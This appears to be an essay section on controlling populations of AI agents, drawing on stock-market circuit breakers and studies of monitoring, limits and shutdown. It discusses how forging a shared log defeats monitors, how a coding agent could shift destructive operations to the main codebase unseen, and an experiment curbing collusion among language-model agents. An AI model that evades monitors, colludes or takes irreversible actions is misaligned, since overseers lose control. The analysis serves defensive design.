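In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, level 1 halts stopped the market on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The S&P 500 ended those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%, without reaching the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. But some of its members operated the rules under review, and nobody can observe the same days without halts. There is also no reason to expect a halt to reverse a fall that has a real cause. In 2010 prices recovered because little about the companies had changed, whereas in March 2020 investors had good reason to think profits would fall.

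### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

If traders expect a halt after a 7% fall, those who need to sell may rush to do so after a 6% fall, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam described it in a 1994 model, and Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing reach a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, a halt rule makes prices more volatile as they near the threshold, because investors reduce positions that they fear a halt will prevent them from changing.

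The evidence for a magnet effect is mixed. A 2003 study of Taiwan's daily price limits by Cho, Russell and colleagues found that prices sped up towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one. The American working group saw no clear sign of the effect in March 2020.

China had a worse experience in January 2016 with a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. On 7 January the market took about 12 minutes to fall 5%. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% within about two minutes, and the authorities suspended the rule that night. Bad news may explain part of the fall, but sellers also had a strong reason to hurry because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the American rules.

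Trading agents could know the thresholds exactly and react faster than people, so the effect might be stronger among them. If the thresholds were secret, agents could not act ahead of a known trigger point, but it would also be harder to check that whoever calls a halt is applying the rule fairly.

### Limits on how much and how fast

Exchanges can halt trading because every order passes through them. Some other controls could work wherever many agents' actions pass through one shop, payment network or platform.

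A joint exposure limit caps what a whole group can risk. Banking rules already limit what a bank may lend to a group of connected borrowers, treating them as one borrower. For the 10,000 shopping agents described earlier, a payment network might limit their combined spending on one product to $500,000 an hour. Only 2,500 of them could then buy trainers at $200 in that hour. The other 7,500 users could not buy, despite having valid permission, even if the price cut was genuine. The limit could also create a magnet effect, because an agent that expects the allowance to run out has a reason to buy early.

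A shared rate limit restricts how fast a group of agents can act, but not how much they can do in total. For example, Ethereum's exit queue limits how much stake can leave in each epoch, however many stakers are waiting. The drawback is that honest users have to wait when unusually many of them urgently need the same thing.

Random delays spread out actions that a common signal would otherwise trigger at the same time. In the earlier example of the false report about the trainers, suppose each of the 10,000 orders must wait a random time of up to an hour. If the manufacturer denies the report after ten minutes and the agents cancel their waiting orders, only about 1,670 will have bought, and the total loss falls from $800,000 to about $133,000. Without a denial, the delay only postpones the loss. The shop or payment network would have to impose the delay, because an agent that skipped it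 would get ahead of the others. Some currency-trading platforms already delay orders by a random number of milliseconds, though they do this to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders rather than to prevent crashes.

### Mixing models and pooling records

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that society should limit its dependence on any single model before problems occur. A regulator or platform could cap each model's share of important tasks. Suppose agents using three different models fail on 1%, 2% and 3% of days respectively. If all 1,000 agents use the best model, ten fail on an average day. Splitting the agents equally among the models raises this to 20, but a fault in one model then affects about 333 agents instead of 1,000. The benefit is smaller if the models share errors, as models from different providers often do. Differences between agents can also cause problems. One pattern in Darius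 and colleagues' electricity market scenario is chaotic prices caused by interactions between different kinds of agents.

Pooled monitoring combines records from many organisations to look for agents that act alike. After the 2010 flash crash, American regulators ordered a consolidated audit trail, a single database of orders from all stock exchanges and brokers. Brokers did not start reporting to it until 2020. Such a database is expensive, and its operator and anyone who breaks into it can see in detail what every participant does.

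Records used only to explain a crash afterwards may also come too late. The official report on the 36-minute crash of 6 May took almost five months. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI, and that regulation has to become more active.

*Institutional AI*, a recent experiment, tested active control on a group of language-model agents in simulated markets. A monitoring program watched for signs of collusion and applied penalties from a published set of rules. Severe collusion fell from half of the runs to about 6%. Simply telling the agents not to collude made no reliable difference. This is evidence that population-level control can work in a small market with one rule-maker and full records, but not yet that it can work among strangers on an open network.

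| Control | Closest working example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Joint exposure limit | Bank lending to connected borrowers | Blocks some legitimate actions |
| Shared rate limit | Ethereum's exit queue | Delays urgent requests |
| Random delay | Some currency-trading platforms | Slows everyone, and agents may evade it |
| Diversity of models | Ethereum's voluntary mix of clients | Some users get weaker models |
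| Pooled monitoring | The consolidated audit trail | Expense and loss of privacy |
| Authority to stop everyone | Stock exchanges | False alarms and concentrated power |

For AI agents that belong to different organisations, most of these controls are still proposals.

### How quickly a monitor must react

Monitoring can prevent harm only if someone notices the problem and acts in time. In chapter 4 of their study, Nagaraj and Lee calculate when this is possible. In their model, a fault pushes an agent steadily towards a safety limit while monitors check it at intervals. The expected time to detect the fault is

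Δ × (1/2 + ln(1/*α*)/*D*),

where Δ is the time between checks, *α* is the tolerance for false alarms, and *D* measures how much one check reveals. In their example of a trading agent, *α* is 0.001 and *D* is 0.2. With ten checks a second, detection takes about 3.5 seconds. If the agent would need 20 seconds to reach its limit, there is time to stop it. With one check every 30 seconds, detection takes about 17 and a half minutes, and the monitor is useless however accurate each check is.

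More monitors do not always help. If five of them read the same activity log, forging that log defeats all five. They may also measure the wrong thing. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of monitors that count how many destructive operations a coding agent performs but do not record what it performs them on. The agent could move from a scratch copy to the main version of the software without changing the count. Adding another monitor of the same kind would not detect the move, but adding one that recorded the targets would.

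Monitors also do better if they record what agents attempt as well as what happens, because a successful control keeps evidence of the problem out of the results. If a spending limit blocks a thousand bad payments, the account balances look normal, but the blocked attempts show that something is wrong.

### Why monitoring may not prevent irreversible harm

Some actions leave no time to react, such as an instant payment or the deletion of the only copy of a database. Nagaraj and Lee assume that such events occur at a constant rate Λ. The chance of at least one during a period *T* is then

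1 − e^(−Λ*T*).

If an agent's permissions allow one such event every 1,000 days on average, the chance of at least one in a year is about 31%. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot lower this chance, however many monitors there are, however often they check and whatever power they have to intervene. Only prevention can lower it, for example by removing the agent's permission to delete the database.

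The conclusion depends on an assumption called commit exogeneity, which means that the harmful action takes no time and that its rate depends only on what the agent can do, not on anything monitors or operators do while the agent runs. The result follows almost immediately from that assumption. The paper's simulation does not test the assumption, because it draws the time of the harmful event independently of the monitoring.

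The assumption fits a single unexpected action better than a series of them. If one of 1,000 agents deletes a database, its operator can lower the chance that the other 999 will do the same by stopping them immediately. Monitoring could also help if an agent behaved strangely for an hour before the deletion. But monitoring could do little if a bad update made all 1,000 agents delete their databases at the same instant.

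Nagaraj and Lee accept that the assumption fails if an action can still be stopped for some time after it starts. If a bank holds a payment for an hour, even the slow monitor in the earlier example has time to cancel it. They classify such a delay as prevention because someone has to build it in beforehand. That is reasonable, but it means their result is not a case against monitoring in general. Delays and monitors work best together, because a delay without a monitor only postpones the harm.

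Prevention has drawbacks too. An agent without permission to delete records cannot do so when a customer legitimately asks, and a payment delayed by an hour arrives too late for some urgent purchases.

### Agents without an exchange

The five-second pause in 2010 stopped all E-mini trading because the contract traded on only one exchange. Shares traded on many exchanges, so when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of the shares it listed that afternoon, orders could still go elsewhere.

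Agents that cross organisational boundaries can move to even more places. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation can control. A company can stop its own agents, and a shared platform can stop its members' agents if the members have agreed in advance. On open networks, any governance comes from several independent bodies, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call polycentric.

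Those bodies might include model providers, cloud companies and payment networks, each of which could stop some of the agents. Suppose 40% of the 10,000 shopping agents use one provider's model, 30% use another's, and the rest run freely available models on their owners' computers. If both providers cut off service, the remaining 3,000 agents could continue. A payment network could stop all 10,000 from buying, but only if they had no other way to pay. The companies would also have to agree on when to act, and each would lose business if it stopped its customers' agents while the others carried on.

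A body that could stop every agent would solve that problem but create others. It could use its power against a competitor or a political opponent, and attackers would have a single target. It would also make mistakes. A monitor that checks the market once a minute and gives one false alarm per 10,000 checks would halt everything about once a week. Stock exchanges limit these dangers by publishing their thresholds in advance and ending most halts automatically. Rules for agents could do the same and require a second body to approve any longer halt.

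Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause harm. An agent may have paid for a hotel room but not yet sent the guest's name, or sold one investment before buying its replacement. Operators would need to decide in advance which tasks an agent should finish, which it should reverse and which it can safely leave. They would also need a plan for restarting, because 10,000 agents that all resume in the same second could cause another rush. Exchanges reopen with an auction that collects orders and sets one price for them. A market for agents could readmit the agents in small groups.
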